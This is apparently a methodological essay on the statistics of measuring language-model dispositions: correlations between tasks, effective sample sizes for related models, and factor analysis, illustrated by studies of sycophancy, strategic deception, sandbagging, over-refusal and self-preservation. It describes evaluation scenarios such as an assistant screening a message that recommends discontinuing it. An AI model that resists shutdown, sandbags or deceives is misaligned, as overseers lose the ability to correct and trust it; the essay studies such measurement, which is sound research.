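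Krajcsi recommends testing a more varied group in correlational studies. For language models, this means including small and old models, which can create a misleading correlation. Suppose two tasks are uncorrelated among frontier models and among small models, but the small models score two standard deviations lower on both. In a study with equal numbers of each, the correlation is 0.5. It reflects a difference between the two groups, perhaps only in capability, and would not help predict which of two frontier models is more cautious.

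Capability is a likely cause of such correlations. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a single dimension of general capability accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in standard benchmark scores across 77 models. Researchers who study a wide range of models should therefore measure capability separately and check whether the correlation holds among models of similar capability. This check narrows the range of models again, so it requires more of them.

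Researchers can instead change the tasks so that similar models behave differently. Kucina, Wells and colleagues (2023), in *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks*, redesigned tests such as the flanker task so that people had to process the conflicting information. Two of the new versions measured individual differences reliably in under 100 trials. For agents, a researcher might increase the pressure until some models give in about half the time. The researcher should choose the tasks using different models from those in the main study, because the differences found in the pilot may be partly due to chance. A harder task may also measure something else, because a model's response to a mild suggestion may not predict its response to threats.

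### When models are related

Fisher's formula assumes independent models, but models from one company often share training data and methods, and sometimes weights. If one is unusually cautious on both tasks, the company's other models may be too, and each then adds little new evidence.

Survey researchers face the same problem when they interview several people in one household. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, cite Leslie Kish's correction for it, which gives an *effective sample size*, the number of independent models that would carry as much information:

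effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of models per family and ρ is the correlation between scores within a family. For 80 models in ten families of eight, with ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5, so the 80 models provide about as much information as 18 independent models.

Kish's formula applies to an average score. For a correlation between two tasks, the effective number of models usually falls less, because models from the same family are redundant only to the extent that they resemble each other on both tasks. The divisor is then approximately 1 + (m − 1) × ρ₁ × ρ₂, where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the within-family correlations on the two tasks. If both are 0.5, the divisor is 2.75 and the effective number is about 29. The figure of 18 would be right if both were about 0.7.

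The difference between 18 and 29 matters less than the difference between either figure and 80. An observed correlation of 0.3 has these intervals:

| Effective number of models | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 80 | 0.09 to 0.49 |
| 29 | −0.07 to 0.60 |
| 18 | −0.19 to 0.67 |

Adding more models from the same families helps only up to a point. With within-family correlations of 0.5, ten families can never supply more than 40 effective models for a correlation, however many models each company releases. Spreading the same 80 models over 40 families of two raises the effective number from 29 to 64. (Running one model in several harnesses or under several prompts creates the same dependence, since those systems share their weights.)

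A researcher can average the models in each family and correlate the averages, or repeatedly resample whole families to get a confidence interval. Both methods account for the dependence among models in a family, but neither works well with few families. Didenko and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that standard corrections need about 50 clusters (here, families). With 11 to 20 clusters, they give a false-positive rate of 8–12% for a nominal 5% test.

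Another option is to subtract each family's average and test whether models that are more cautious than their family on one task are also more cautious on the other. This removes whatever models in a family share, but it also removes any disposition that differs mainly between companies. The remaining differences may largely reflect model size. Ruan and colleagues found that, within a family, general capability rises closely with training compute.

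### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of whether tests with the same label rank models alike. The researchers ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, using at most 1,000 questions from each. They sorted the benchmarks under eleven labels, four for capabilities (such as reasoning and knowledge) and seven for safety (such as refusal, bias and privacy).

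They then dropped eight benchmarks. On four of these, the best model was so close to the median that the scores barely separated the upper half of the models. The other four ranked models differently from HELM, an earlier large evaluation, apparently because models gave answers in a form that the scoring software could not match. Only three models appeared in both evaluations, so the difference in rankings was weak evidence of a scoring problem, but the models' replies also supported this explanation. On one of the four benchmarks, Llama-2-70B gave no scorable answer to any question.

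Desai and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares the models' ranks instead of their scores, for every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks. They resampled whole families to obtain intervals for the average correlations. Capability benchmarks with the same label correlated consistently. Correlations within the refusal, bias and safety detection (recognising harmful text) labels varied widely and were often near zero or negative. Two benchmarks labelled as measuring bias might therefore rank the same models in unrelated orders.

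A second analysis used answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers hid 20% of the answers and predicted them in two ways, with one latent trait for both benchmarks or with a separate trait for each. They measured accuracy as the probability of ranking a correct answer above an incorrect one. Among pairs with the same label, separate traits raised this probability by an average of 0.012 for capability benchmarks and 0.032 for safety benchmarks. Both gains are small, but the larger gain for safety again suggests that safety labels group together benchmarks that measure different things.

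The strongest sign of a shared disposition came from benchmarks with two different labels. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks, which penalise refusing harmless ones. A general readiness to refuse would explain this, since it raises one score and lowers the other. Modelling the two as separate traits improved prediction by 0.062, the largest gain for any combination. This gain may come from the direction of scoring rather than from separate causes, because the shared-trait model cannot represent an inverse relationship.

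Benchmarks also correlated more strongly when they were scored in the same way. In a regression across pairs of benchmarks, a shared answer format predicted a higher correlation about twice as strongly as a shared label did. When the researchers distinguished only between benchmarks scored by a judge model and all others, a shared label no longer predicted a higher correlation. Run error is independent between two tasks and lowers their correlation, but a judge that favours certain models on both tasks raises it. Researchers testing a disposition should therefore include tasks scored in different ways.

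A correlation near zero is good evidence against a strong link between two benchmarks, though a weak or moderate one remains possible. If two benchmarks correlate at exactly zero across 53 independent models, the interval runs from about −0.27 to 0.27. If each of the 31 families counts as only one model, the interval widens to ±0.35. The 31 families come from 15 developers, because the list treats Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5, for example, as separate families. If all of a developer's models were so alike that they counted as one, the interval would be ±0.51. These figures are approximate, and intervals for rank correlations are usually slightly wider.

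Averages over many pairs are steadier than any single correlation, and the main pattern held when Desai and colleagues analysed 27 older and 26 newer models separately. A study with many tasks can combine its pairs into one overall test, but it needs a method that accounts for the pairs sharing models. The 56 benchmarks consist of single questions and replies, so the weak agreement between them may not carry over to agents. Desai and colleagues do not treat this weak agreement as proof that the tests are poor, since a concept such as bias may have several unrelated parts.

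Desai and colleagues have published their scores, so a researcher with a new single-turn test of caution could run it on some of the same models and correlate the results with dozens of existing benchmarks. The researcher would not need to repeat the original data collection, which took about 1,050 hours of computing on advanced chips.

### What the tested models are a sample of

A confidence interval for a correlation describes how much the result would vary across random samples of models. But researchers choose models that are available, affordable and well known rather than sampling at random, and several may come from the same developer.

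Models, like tasks, can be treated as fixed or random factors. A company choosing among the eight models in a study can treat them as fixed, so the choice of models adds no sampling error. But a claim that caution is a latent trait of language models should also hold for models outside the study, including ones nobody has built yet, so it requires treating models as random.

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) analyze 285 models from 170 families in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They describe families as a working grouping, not as a random sample from a finite list of all possible families, so their measures of uncertainty depend on their assumed statistical model, in which families vary around a common average. Under that assumption, they prove that the estimates become accurate as the number of families grows, even if the number of models in each family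 stays fixed.

The number of families depends on how a family is defined. Cai and colleagues count Llama 3 and its instruction-tuned version as two families, because they cannot predict how the extra training will change a model's behaviour. This may suit a study of capability, but the two versions share most of their training, so they may barely differ on some dispositions. A researcher can check how much the definition matters by estimating the within-family correlation under each one and reporting how the interval changes.

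Ruan and colleagues found that 10 to 20 well-chosen models can be enough for many of their predictions about capabilities. This fits the power formula, because capability benchmarks correlate strongly and a true correlation of 0.9 takes only about seven models to detect. The finding is little evidence that so few models would be enough for dispositions, where correlations may be closer to 0.3. Ruan and colleagues also warn that this type of analysis depends heavily on which models and benchmarks the researcher chooses.

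The most direct check is to predict the behaviour of models that were not used in the analysis. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted predictions in advance and committed to testing them on future models. A study of caution could do the same, using scores on one task to predict how newly released models from other developers will rank on the second.

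## What sample sizes factor analysis needs

With 37 tasks, there are 666 pairwise correlations to interpret. *Factor analysis* explains a set of correlations with a few latent variables, called *factors*. Researchers who report a general trait in language models usually rely on this method or a closely related one, and some have used it with fewer than 30 models.

### From scores to loadings

Suppose researchers test a group of language models on four tasks, average each model's runs, and rescale the averages so that every task has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The *common factor model* with one factor describes each score as

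score on task i = λ(i) × F + U(i)

F is the language model's level of the latent trait. λ(i) is the *loading* of task i, which is how strongly the task is linked to the trait. U(i) is the unique part of the score, which contains run error and whatever is peculiar to that model on that task. The method assumes that the unique parts are unrelated to the trait and to one another. Two tasks then correlate only because both depend on F, and their correlation is the product of their loadings.

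Say that the loadings are 0.9 for measuring blocks, 0.8 for checking invoices, 0.7 for deleting files and 0.6 for scheduling meetings. The expected correlations are:

| | Invoices | Files | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Invoices | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Files | | | 0.42 |

Researchers see only the correlations and have to work backwards to the loadings. To find the loading of the blocks task, they can multiply its correlations with invoices and with files, then divide by the correlation between invoices and files. This gives 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, which is the square of the loading, so the loading is 0.9. Using meetings in place of files gives 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48, which is also 0.81. This agreement is evidence for a single factor, because four loadings then reproduce all six correlations. In real data the answers always differ a little, so software searches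 for the loadings whose products come closest to all the observed correlations.

With several factors, each score has one term per factor, and many sets of loadings fit the correlations equally well. Researchers then *rotate* the solution by choosing a set in which each task depends mainly on one factor.

With one factor, the squared loading is the *communality*, the share of a task's variance that the factor explains. Here it is 0.81 for blocks and 0.36 for meetings. If all tasks load equally, the communality equals the mean correlation r in the Spearman-Brown formula, so r = 0.3 corresponds to loadings of 0.55.

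Some researchers instead use *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of the tasks that varies most across the models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that this amounts to a factor model without the unique parts, so it treats all variance as shared. In the example, the first component accounts for 67% of the variance in the four tasks, while the factor accounts for 57.5%. The component's loadings are 0.89, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.73, and the weakest task's loading increases the most relative to the factor model. The gap between the two methods narrows as the number of tasks grows.

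### Parallel analysis

An *eigenvalue* is the amount of variance that one component accounts for, with each task contributing a variance of 1. The eigenvalues of four tasks therefore add to 4, and the first one in the example is 2.69. If the tasks were unrelated and the sample were infinitely large, every eigenvalue would be 1. In a small sample, unrelated tasks correlate by chance, and the first component captures these correlations, so its eigenvalue is well above 1.

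*Parallel analysis*, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, estimates how large eigenvalues can get by chance alone. The researcher generates random scores for the same number of subjects and measures, with no link between the measures, and calculates the eigenvalues. (A *subject* is whatever fills one row of the data, such as a person or a language model.) After many repetitions, often 1,000, the researcher takes the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues. A factor counts only if its eigenvalue in the real data is higher.

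For n subjects and p measures, the largest random eigenvalue is roughly (1 + √(p/n))². It depends heavily on the number of subjects:

| Subjects | 10 measures | 37 measures | 240 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 17.3 |
| 80 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| 156 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 375 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.2 |

Parallel analysis works best for the first factor. A strong first factor accounts for much of the variance, so less remains for later factors than remains at the same stage in the random data. The thresholds set by the random data are then too high for later factors, and parallel analysis can miss them.

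### Rules of thumb and what replaced them

Textbooks long advised a minimum of 100, 200 or 300 subjects, or a fixed number per measure, such as five. At five per measure, a study with 37 measures needs 185 subjects and one with 240 needs 1,200. These rules don't account for how strongly the measures depend on the factors.

*Sample size in factor analysis* (MacCallum, Widaman and colleagues, 1999) explains why the size of the loadings matters. In any sample, the unique parts of two tasks correlate somewhat by chance, which shifts the correlation between the tasks in proportion to the size of the unique parts. Suppose the chance correlation is 0.2. If both tasks have loadings of 0.9, their unique parts make up 19% of the variance, and the correlation shifts by 0.2 × 0.19 = 0.04 from its true value of 0.81. If both have loadings of 0.5, the unique parts make up 75%, and the correlation shifts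 by 0.15 from a true value of only 0.25.

MacCallum and colleagues simulated samples of 60 to 400 subjects. When the factors explained at least 60% of each measure's variance (its communality) and each factor had many measures, 60 subjects were enough to recover the loadings well. With communalities around 0.5, they recommend 100 to 200 subjects. With low communalities and few measures per factor, even 500 may be too few.

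De Winter, Dodou and Wieringa (2009), in *Exploratory factor analysis with small sample sizes*, found in simulations that fewer than 50 subjects can be enough when loadings are high and there are few factors and many measures. They add that such conditions may be uncommon in behavioural data.

A small sample can also give impossible results. With 24 models, when the true correlation is 0.56, the sample correlation will fall between about 0.20 and 0.79 in 95% of samples. If the sample correlation between invoices and files were 0.40 and the other two matched their true values, the squared loading of the blocks task would be 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.40 = 1.13, which would mean the factor explained 113% of that task's variance.

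The number of subjects needed also depends on the question. Determining whether one dominant factor exists takes the fewest, because all the correlations together provide evidence about it. Determining how many factors there are takes more, because the later ones are weaker and harder to distinguish from chance. Determining which factors each measure loads on takes the most, because each loading depends mostly on that one measure's correlations.

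### A dominant factor in 24 models

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models from nine developers in 904 scenarios that put the model under pressure. In one, a user wants help polishing an investor pitch for a business that loses $90 on every customer, and cites experience as a founder when the model objects. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 to 5. Averaging each model's scores for each of 37 behaviours, such as sycophancy and power-seeking, gave a table of 24 rows and 37 columns. Each row is a model, which is the right subject for a claim about models.

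The paper calls its method factor analysis, but it used principal components. The first eigenvalue was 22.28, so the first component accounted for 60.2% of the variance. Chance doesn't plausibly explain an eigenvalue that large, since the 95th percentile for random data in parallel analysis was 5.34. Family resemblances between the models don't plausibly explain it either, since random data from even nine independent models would give an eigenvalue of only about 9. The conditions that de Winter and colleagues describe also hold for most of the behaviours, because 27 of the 37 load above 0.7 on the component.

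Petrova and Burden acknowledge that they have fewer models than behaviours, but they argue that the result is robust because several indicators agree: parallel analysis, the share of variance explained, a mean correlation of 0.54 between behaviours, and a value of 0.978 for *Cronbach's alpha*, a measure of how reliable the average of all the behaviours is. These indicators are largely redundant. Putting r = 0.54 and 37 measures into the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.978, and a mean correlation of 0.54 guarantees a first eigenvalue of at least 1 + 36 × 0.54 = 20.4. All of the indicators come from the same correlations in the same 24 models, so their agreement is weak evidence that new models would give the same result.

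The component may also reflect the judge's preferences rather than a disposition. If the judge prefers how certain models write, it could score those models higher on all 37 behaviours. Petrova and Burden had two other judge models score about 450 of the conversations, and these scores correlated with those of Opus 4.5 at 0.72 and 0.77. This limits how much of the component can come from one judge's preference, but all three judges could share the same preference.

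Capability might also explain the general factor. Petrova and Burden found a correlation of 0.72 between the general factor and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, across the 19 models that had a score. They conclude that capability explains about 52% of the variance in alignment. With only 19 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.39 to 0.88, so the share could be from 16% to 78%.

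As a rough calculation, if capability explains 52% of the general factor (the first component), removing it leaves 48% of 22.28, or 10.7, which is still twice the random threshold. If capability explains 78%, about 5 is left, which random data could produce. The 24 models are therefore enough to show that most of these behaviours are correlated, but too few to show that they would remain correlated among equally capable models.

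### Whether there is only one factor

Parallel analysis kept only the first component, and Petrova and Burden read this as support for a one-factor solution. The evidence against further factors is much weaker than the evidence for the first. The second component had an eigenvalue of 2.9 (7.8% of the variance), below the value of around 4 that is typical for random data of this size. But after the first component, about 32 of the 37 units of variance remain in the random data and fewer than 15 in the real data, so 2.9 is a larger share of what remains than 4 would be in random data.

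A factor that affects only a few behaviours would be especially hard to find. If five behaviours shared a second trait with loadings of 0.6, the trait would add only 5 × 0.6² = 1.8 units of variance, and parallel analysis with 24 models would very probably discard it.

A high average correlation between tasks reveals little about the number of factors. Kearns describes an analysis by Burnell and colleagues of 29 language models on 27 tasks. The mean correlation between tasks was 0.56, almost the same as in Petrova and Burden's data, but Burnell and colleagues settled on three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. These factors correlated with one another, so the results are compatible with a general factor too. The two studies also used different tasks, so they don't contradict each other. But with 24 or 29 models, the choice between one broad factor and several related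 ones depends partly on the researchers' judgment.

### The loading of self-preservation

Of the 37 behaviours, only self-preservation had a negative loading on the first component (−0.113). Petrova and Burden suggest that self-preservation may be unrelated, or even opposed, to general alignment, and that it may need separate attention in training.

A loading on a principal component is the correlation between the measure and the component, so Fisher's formula gives an approximate confidence interval for it. With 24 models, the 95% interval for an observed loading of −0.113 runs from −0.49 to 0.30, so the true loading could be negative, zero or positive. It would take about 300 independent models for the interval around −0.113 to exclude zero.

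The individual correlations are no more informative. The most negative of the 36, between self-preservation and resistance to harmful system prompts, was −0.26. Two unrelated behaviours would correlate at least this strongly in about one in five samples of 24 models, and the chance of finding at least one such correlation among 36 is higher still.

The direction of the supposed effect is also unclear. A score of 5 on a self-preservation scenario means that the model supported human control, for instance by favouring a switch that could terminate it. A negative loading would therefore mean that models with better overall scores were slightly worse at accepting shutdown. But at one point the paper reports the opposite, that models high on the general factor show less self-preserving behaviour.

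The same number of models gives a precise estimate when a loading is high. Strategic deception had a loading of 0.963, with an interval from about 0.92 to 0.98. The next table gives approximate intervals for other loadings and sample sizes.

| Observed loading | 24 models | 80 models | 156 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 to 0.40 | −0.22 to 0.22 | −0.16 to 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 to 0.75 | 0.31 to 0.65 | 0.37 to 0.61 |
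| 0.9 | 0.78 to 0.96 | 0.85 to 0.93 | 0.87 to 0.93 |

These intervals are, if anything, too narrow, because they assume that the models are independent and treat the component as known, although it was estimated from the same data. With several rotated factors, it is also uncertain how to separate them.

A loading, like a correlation between two tasks, can also be low because the models' scores hardly differ. Sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation) had a loading of 0.232, and nearly all models scored close to the maximum on it. Evaluation awareness had a loading of 0.365, and all 24 models scored between 4.40 and 5.00. A claim that one behaviour is separate from the general factor therefore needs both enough models and evidence that the behaviour's scores are reliable.

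### One factor in 156 models

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed scores for 156 distinct language models from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The scores came from ten capability benchmarks covering science questions, programming, mathematics and tool use. Parallel analysis gave one factor, which explained 75% of the variance.

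The ten loadings ranged from 0.768 to 0.943, so the communalities ranged from 0.59 to 0.89. Haznitrama and colleagues justify their sample size with the rule that factor analysis needs more than 100 subjects. By MacCallum and colleagues' reasoning, about 60 independent models would probably have been enough for loadings this high. The larger sample still helps, because it narrows the interval for the lowest loading to roughly 0.70 to 0.83.

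A list of 156 models contains fewer than 156 independent ones, and the shortfall depends on how the list was compiled. Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and kept 591 after removing redundant entries. Haznitrama and colleagues did not adjust for related models. If their 156 models carried only as much information as 30 independent ones, the interval for the lowest loading would widen to about 0.56 to 0.88, which would still support the conclusion that all ten benchmarks depend heavily on one factor.

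This robustness comes in large part from the strong correlations between capability benchmarks. Kearns argues that the dominant factor behind them is largely a proxy for model size. If ten measures of caution had loadings of 0.4, their mean correlation would be 0.16 and their communalities would be far below the range in which small samples work.

### 25 models counted as 375 rows

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked 25 models from 17 developers to rate 240 statements about their own behaviour, such as "I would rather over-refuse than under-refuse". Each model rated each statement 30 times. The factor analysis used the first 15 runs, with one row per model per run, for a total of 25 × 15 = 375 rows.

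Contreras recognised that runs of one model are not independent and gave each row a weight of 1/15, which correctly makes the effective sample size 25. Because every row has the same weight, the weighting leaves the correlations, and therefore the loadings, unchanged. It changes only the sample size that should be used in a formula for standard errors.

Contreras asked every question in a fresh conversation, so the extra rows, like the paired blocks and invoice runs, contain no information about how traits correlate. Consistent with this, when Contreras calculated Cronbach's alpha within each model, treating that model's 30 runs as the subjects, most values were close to zero, so the answers hardly varied together from run to run. The correlations in the full table therefore come almost entirely from differences between the 25 models.

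Counting runs as subjects can make a dataset look adequate. Before a factor analysis, researchers often calculate the *Kaiser-Meyer-Olkin* index, which measures how well the correlations suit the method. The calculation requires more subjects than measures. Petrova and Burden say that they could not run such tests with 24 models and 37 behaviours. Contreras had a much worse ratio, with 25 models and 240 statements, but reports a good value of 0.798. The calculation was possible only because it used 375 rows instead of one per model.

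The same choice can distort parallel analysis. Differences between 25 models can spread over at most 24 dimensions. If the 240 statements were completely unrelated and every model always repeated its answers, the 24 eigenvalues would average 10. The largest eigenvalue of random data with 375 rows is only about 3.2, so parallel analysis could suggest some 20 factors even for unrelated statements. In the study, it suggested 19. Contreras judged most of these to be small by-products of the method, compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose five, although the preregistered plan had made parallel analysis the primary rule.

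### What the replications repeated

Contreras named the five factors responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity, and used replication as the evidence for them. In the main test, Contreras repeated the analysis on runs 16 to 30 and compared the loadings using *Tucker's congruence coefficient*, which is 1 when two sets of loadings have the same pattern. All five factors scored at least 0.957. Averaging each model's runs first, so that the table had only 25 rows, gave the same factors with coefficients of at least 0.990.

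Both tests show that run error did not create the factors, but because they reused the 25 models from the original analysis, they cannot show that the factors would appear in other models. With 25 models, two unrelated statements correlate beyond 0.40 in either direction about 5% of the time. If all 240 statements were unrelated, about 1,400 of their 28,680 pairs would reach that level by chance. Since each model's answers are stable, these chance correlations appear in both halves of the runs. Contreras is therefore wrong to treat the agreement between halves as evidence that the factors extend to new models.

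A more relevant test removed one developer's models at a time and repeated the analysis. For 13 of the 17 developers, every factor still had a coefficient of at least 0.90. The weakest coefficient fell to 0.839 without Google's models, 0.806 without Anthropic's and 0.611 without OpenAI's. Even this test is lenient, because each new sample shares at least 21 models with the original.

Verbosity was the factor that changed most without OpenAI's models, probably because of one model, GPT-5.4 Nano, whose self-reported verbosity was 3.72 standard deviations below the average. The squares of 25 standardised scores add up to about 25, and 3.72² is 13.8, so this model accounts for more than half the variance in verbosity. A single subject could not have so much influence in a sample of several hundred.

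Contreras also compared the self-descriptions with behaviour. The 25 models answered 20 everyday prompts five times each, and 151 people rated 300 of the 2,500 replies on the same five factors. The correlation between self-description and human rating averaged 0.09 across the factors, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but GPT-5.4 Nano alone contributes about two thirds of that. For guardedness, human raters and judge models agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.63, but the models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at −0.14.

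The five factors are highly repeatable descriptions of how these 25 models answer questions about themselves. Whether the same five would appear in another 25 models is unknown, and there is little sign that four of the factors match a disposition in the models' behaviour.

### Personas as subjects

Researchers can also enlarge a sample by giving one model many *personas*, descriptions of people for it to play. If a model answers a questionnaire as 500 different people, the table has 500 rows, which is more than most textbook rules require.

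Unlike runs, personas produce rows with real correlations. A model will answer incautiously throughout when told to play a reckless gambler and cautiously throughout when told to play a careful accountant, so factor analysis of the 500 rows would find a strong caution factor. But that factor describes how the model groups answers when it portrays a person. The model's own caution, without a persona, never varied because there was only one model, so the sample size for a claim about a trait that distinguishes language models is 1.

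Combining personas with several models does not solve the problem. If ten models each play 50 personas, and personas account for 90% of the variance in the answers, the correlations across the 500 rows mainly reflect the personas. A factor that separates gamblers from accountants may then be unrelated to how the ten models differ. A researcher can average each model's answers across the 50 personas and analyse the ten averages, but ten rows are rarely enough for factor analysis.

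Rows for different harnesses, temperatures or wordings can serve as separate subjects in a study of how one model's behaviour changes with its circumstances, but in a study of how models differ they are repeated measurements of the same subject.

### Checks for a published factor analysis

A reader should first check what each row of the data represents, then count the distinct models and their developers. If there are more rows than models, the sample size for any claim about models is the number of models. If a study has fewer models than measures but reports a Kaiser-Meyer-Olkin index, that is a sign that its rows represent something other than models.

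The reader can then compare the first eigenvalue with (1 + √(p/n))², using the number of models for n. If a paper reports only the share of variance, multiplying that share by the number of measures gives the eigenvalue. For example, a first component that explains 30% of the variance in 20 measures has an eigenvalue of 6. With 100 models, the random value is about 2.1, so the component is clearly real. With ten models, it is about 5.8, so the result is hardly better than chance. If the study pooled several rows per model, this comparison is valid only after repeating the analysis on each model's averages.

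Fisher's formula gives a rough confidence interval for any single loading a paper discusses. This check matters most for low and negative loadings, because papers tend to interpret them as exceptions and small samples estimate them least accurately. It also helps to look up how widely the models' scores on that measure varied.

Readers of a replication should check whether it used new models or only new runs of the old ones. If the paper publishes a standardised score for each model, readers can calculate the share of variance that comes from the most extreme model by squaring its score and dividing by the number of models. A model 3 standard deviations from the average contributes 36% of the variance in a sample of 25 models and 6% in a sample of 156.

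## How to design a study that can detect a trait or reject one

Readers of a published study can't add models if it tested too few, so researchers who want a clear answer have to decide before the first run which explanations they are comparing, how weak a consistency they want to be able to detect, and which results would count against a trait.

### Six explanations and their predictions

Suppose a researcher measures how often each model asks for permission before it acts, in a dozen different tasks. At least six explanations could account for the pattern of scores:

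| Explanation | Correlations between tasks | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One trait | Positive for all pairs | They persist among equally capable models and within companies |
| Several narrow traits | Positive within groups of tasks, near zero between groups | The same groups appear with new tasks |
| General capability | Positive for all pairs | They vanish among equally capable models |
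| Company style | Positive for all pairs | They vanish within companies |
| If-then profiles | Weak | Each model's pattern of high and low scores reappears in new tasks of the same kinds |
| No consistency | Near zero | A model's pattern does not carry over to new tasks |

Researchers can mistake several narrow traits for a single trait if they sample only one of them. Romero and colleagues treat cooperativeness and competitiveness as separate propensities because an agent can be high on both, as in team games. Their battery tests each of 28 propensities in ten contexts, so researchers can check whether tasks for one propensity correlate more with each other than with tasks for another.

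Company style can affect how models respond to a change as well as how they behave on average. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, studied "unsanctioned" behaviour, meaning actions that violate norms or people's intentions. When they added irrelevant material to the agent's surroundings, such behaviour became more common in Anthropic's models and less common in Meta's, and hardly changed in Google's. (Company style and a trait are not always rivals, since one company's training may have made all its models cautious.)

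The psychologists Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued that a person's consistency often lies in an *if-then profile*, a stable pattern of doing one thing in one kind of situation and something else in another. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) breaks behaviour into a stable level, a response to the situation, noise, and a term for how a particular person responds in a particular context. For language models, that last term is the model-by-task term.

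Models A and B might ask for permission equally often on average, but A mostly when a supervisor is online and B mostly when nobody is. Mischel's two people similarly had the same average level of aggression but were aggressive in different situations. To tell a stable profile from a peculiarity of one task, the study needs at least two different tasks with a supervisor online and two without.

### How one factor can appear without one cause

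Even a perfect one-factor result would not prove that a single property of the models causes it. Charles Spearman explained the correlations between mental tests by a single general factor of intelligence. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 with dice experiments in which overlapping causes produced the same pattern. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) describes the mature version of Thomson's theory, in which each test draws at random on many small, independent causes called "bonds".

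For agents, the bonds could be 1,000 small habits, such as rereading a file before editing it or stopping at an error message. Suppose that each habit varies independently between models and that every task uses a random selection of them. Two tasks then correlate because some habits affect both:

correlation = shared habits / √(habits in task 1 × habits in task 2)

If measuring blocks uses 810 of the 1,000 habits and checking invoices uses 640, they share about 0.81 × 0.64 × 1,000 = 518 by chance, so their correlation is 518 / √(810 × 640) = 0.72. If deleting files uses 490 habits and scheduling meetings uses 360, the same formula gives all six correlations in the earlier factor-analysis example, where a single trait had loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. A factor analysis would report one factor with exactly those loadings, even though no single property of the models produces it.

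Testing more AI models would not help, because both accounts predict the same correlations at any sample size. *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) calls the two accounts "statistically indistinguishable", although they describe the brain's workings very differently.

Tredoux objects that Thomson's theory assumes much of what it is meant to explain. The bonds must be able to help with any test, so together they amount to a general ability divided into small parts, and the share of bonds that a test uses is equivalent to its loading. The objection also applies to agents, because a habit that makes a model more cautious in one task and less cautious in another would not produce positive correlations everywhere. But a thousand habits that all favour caution would still be separate causes, and a developer who changed one would barely affect the rest.

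Repeated runs offer a partial test between the two accounts. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) tentatively suggests that the accounts might differ in their expected scores. If one trait determined everything except noise, a single number per model would fix its expected score on every task, and averages over many runs would reveal any departure from this. However, the test cannot rule out a trait that operates alongside task-specific effects, which is the kind most researchers have in mind.

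Intervening on a model gives more direct evidence. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) searched an 8-billion-parameter model for features (directions in its internal activity) linked to personality traits. The feature they chose for conscientiousness was active in 347 of 500 descriptions of conscientious reactions and 31 of 500 descriptions of the opposite. Strengthening or weakening the chosen features shifted the model's choices in both directions across a separate set of situations, which is the effect a single cause would have. But the experiment used one model, so it does not show that differences in such a feature explain why some models are more conscientious than others.

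### Measuring changes as well as rates

Tasks can distinguish between explanations only if the explanations predict different results on them. Järviniemi and colleagues give the example of a model that interferes with its own shutdown much less often than other models do. This could reflect a weaker tendency to preserve itself or a weaker tendency to interfere with any procedure people have set up. A better test compares how often the model interferes when this would prevent the shutdown and when it would make no difference. If the model tends to preserve itself, it should interfere more often in the first case.

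The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, built 11 environments on this principle. In one, an assistant decides which workplace messages a chief executive should see, and one message recommends discontinuing the assistant. Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 factors independently of one another. Six were *strategic*, meaning that they affected whether unsanctioned behaviour would serve the model's goals, such as a threat of replacement. The other six, such as the calendar date, were not. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models and fitted a logistic regression:

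log-odds of unsanctioned behaviour = baseline + effect of factor 1 + … + effect of factor 12

When several models or environments were analysed together, each combination of model and environment had its own baseline, and changes were measured on a scale based on odds. On this scale, a rise in the rate of misbehaviour from 5% to 10% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%, since both roughly double the odds. This makes it easier to compare a model that often misbehaves with one that seldom does.

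A study of caution could record, for each model and task, how much more often the model asks for permission before an irreversible action than before one that is easy to undo. A model that always asks would score zero instead of appearing the most cautious. This difference is noisier than either rate alone because it includes the run-to-run error of both.

### The smallest consistency worth detecting

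A study can reject a trait only if the researcher has specified how weak the trait must be to count as absent. The single-task ICC measures this strength. It is the share of the variance between models on one task that reflects their general level, and it equals the expected correlation between two tasks.

An ICC of 0.1 is a defensible lower bound for many purposes. Even a perfect measure of such a trait would correlate with behaviour on a new task at only √0.1 = 0.32, and a researcher would need 36 tasks to measure it with a reliability of 0.8. A company that wants to choose between models using a short test might set the bound at 0.3.

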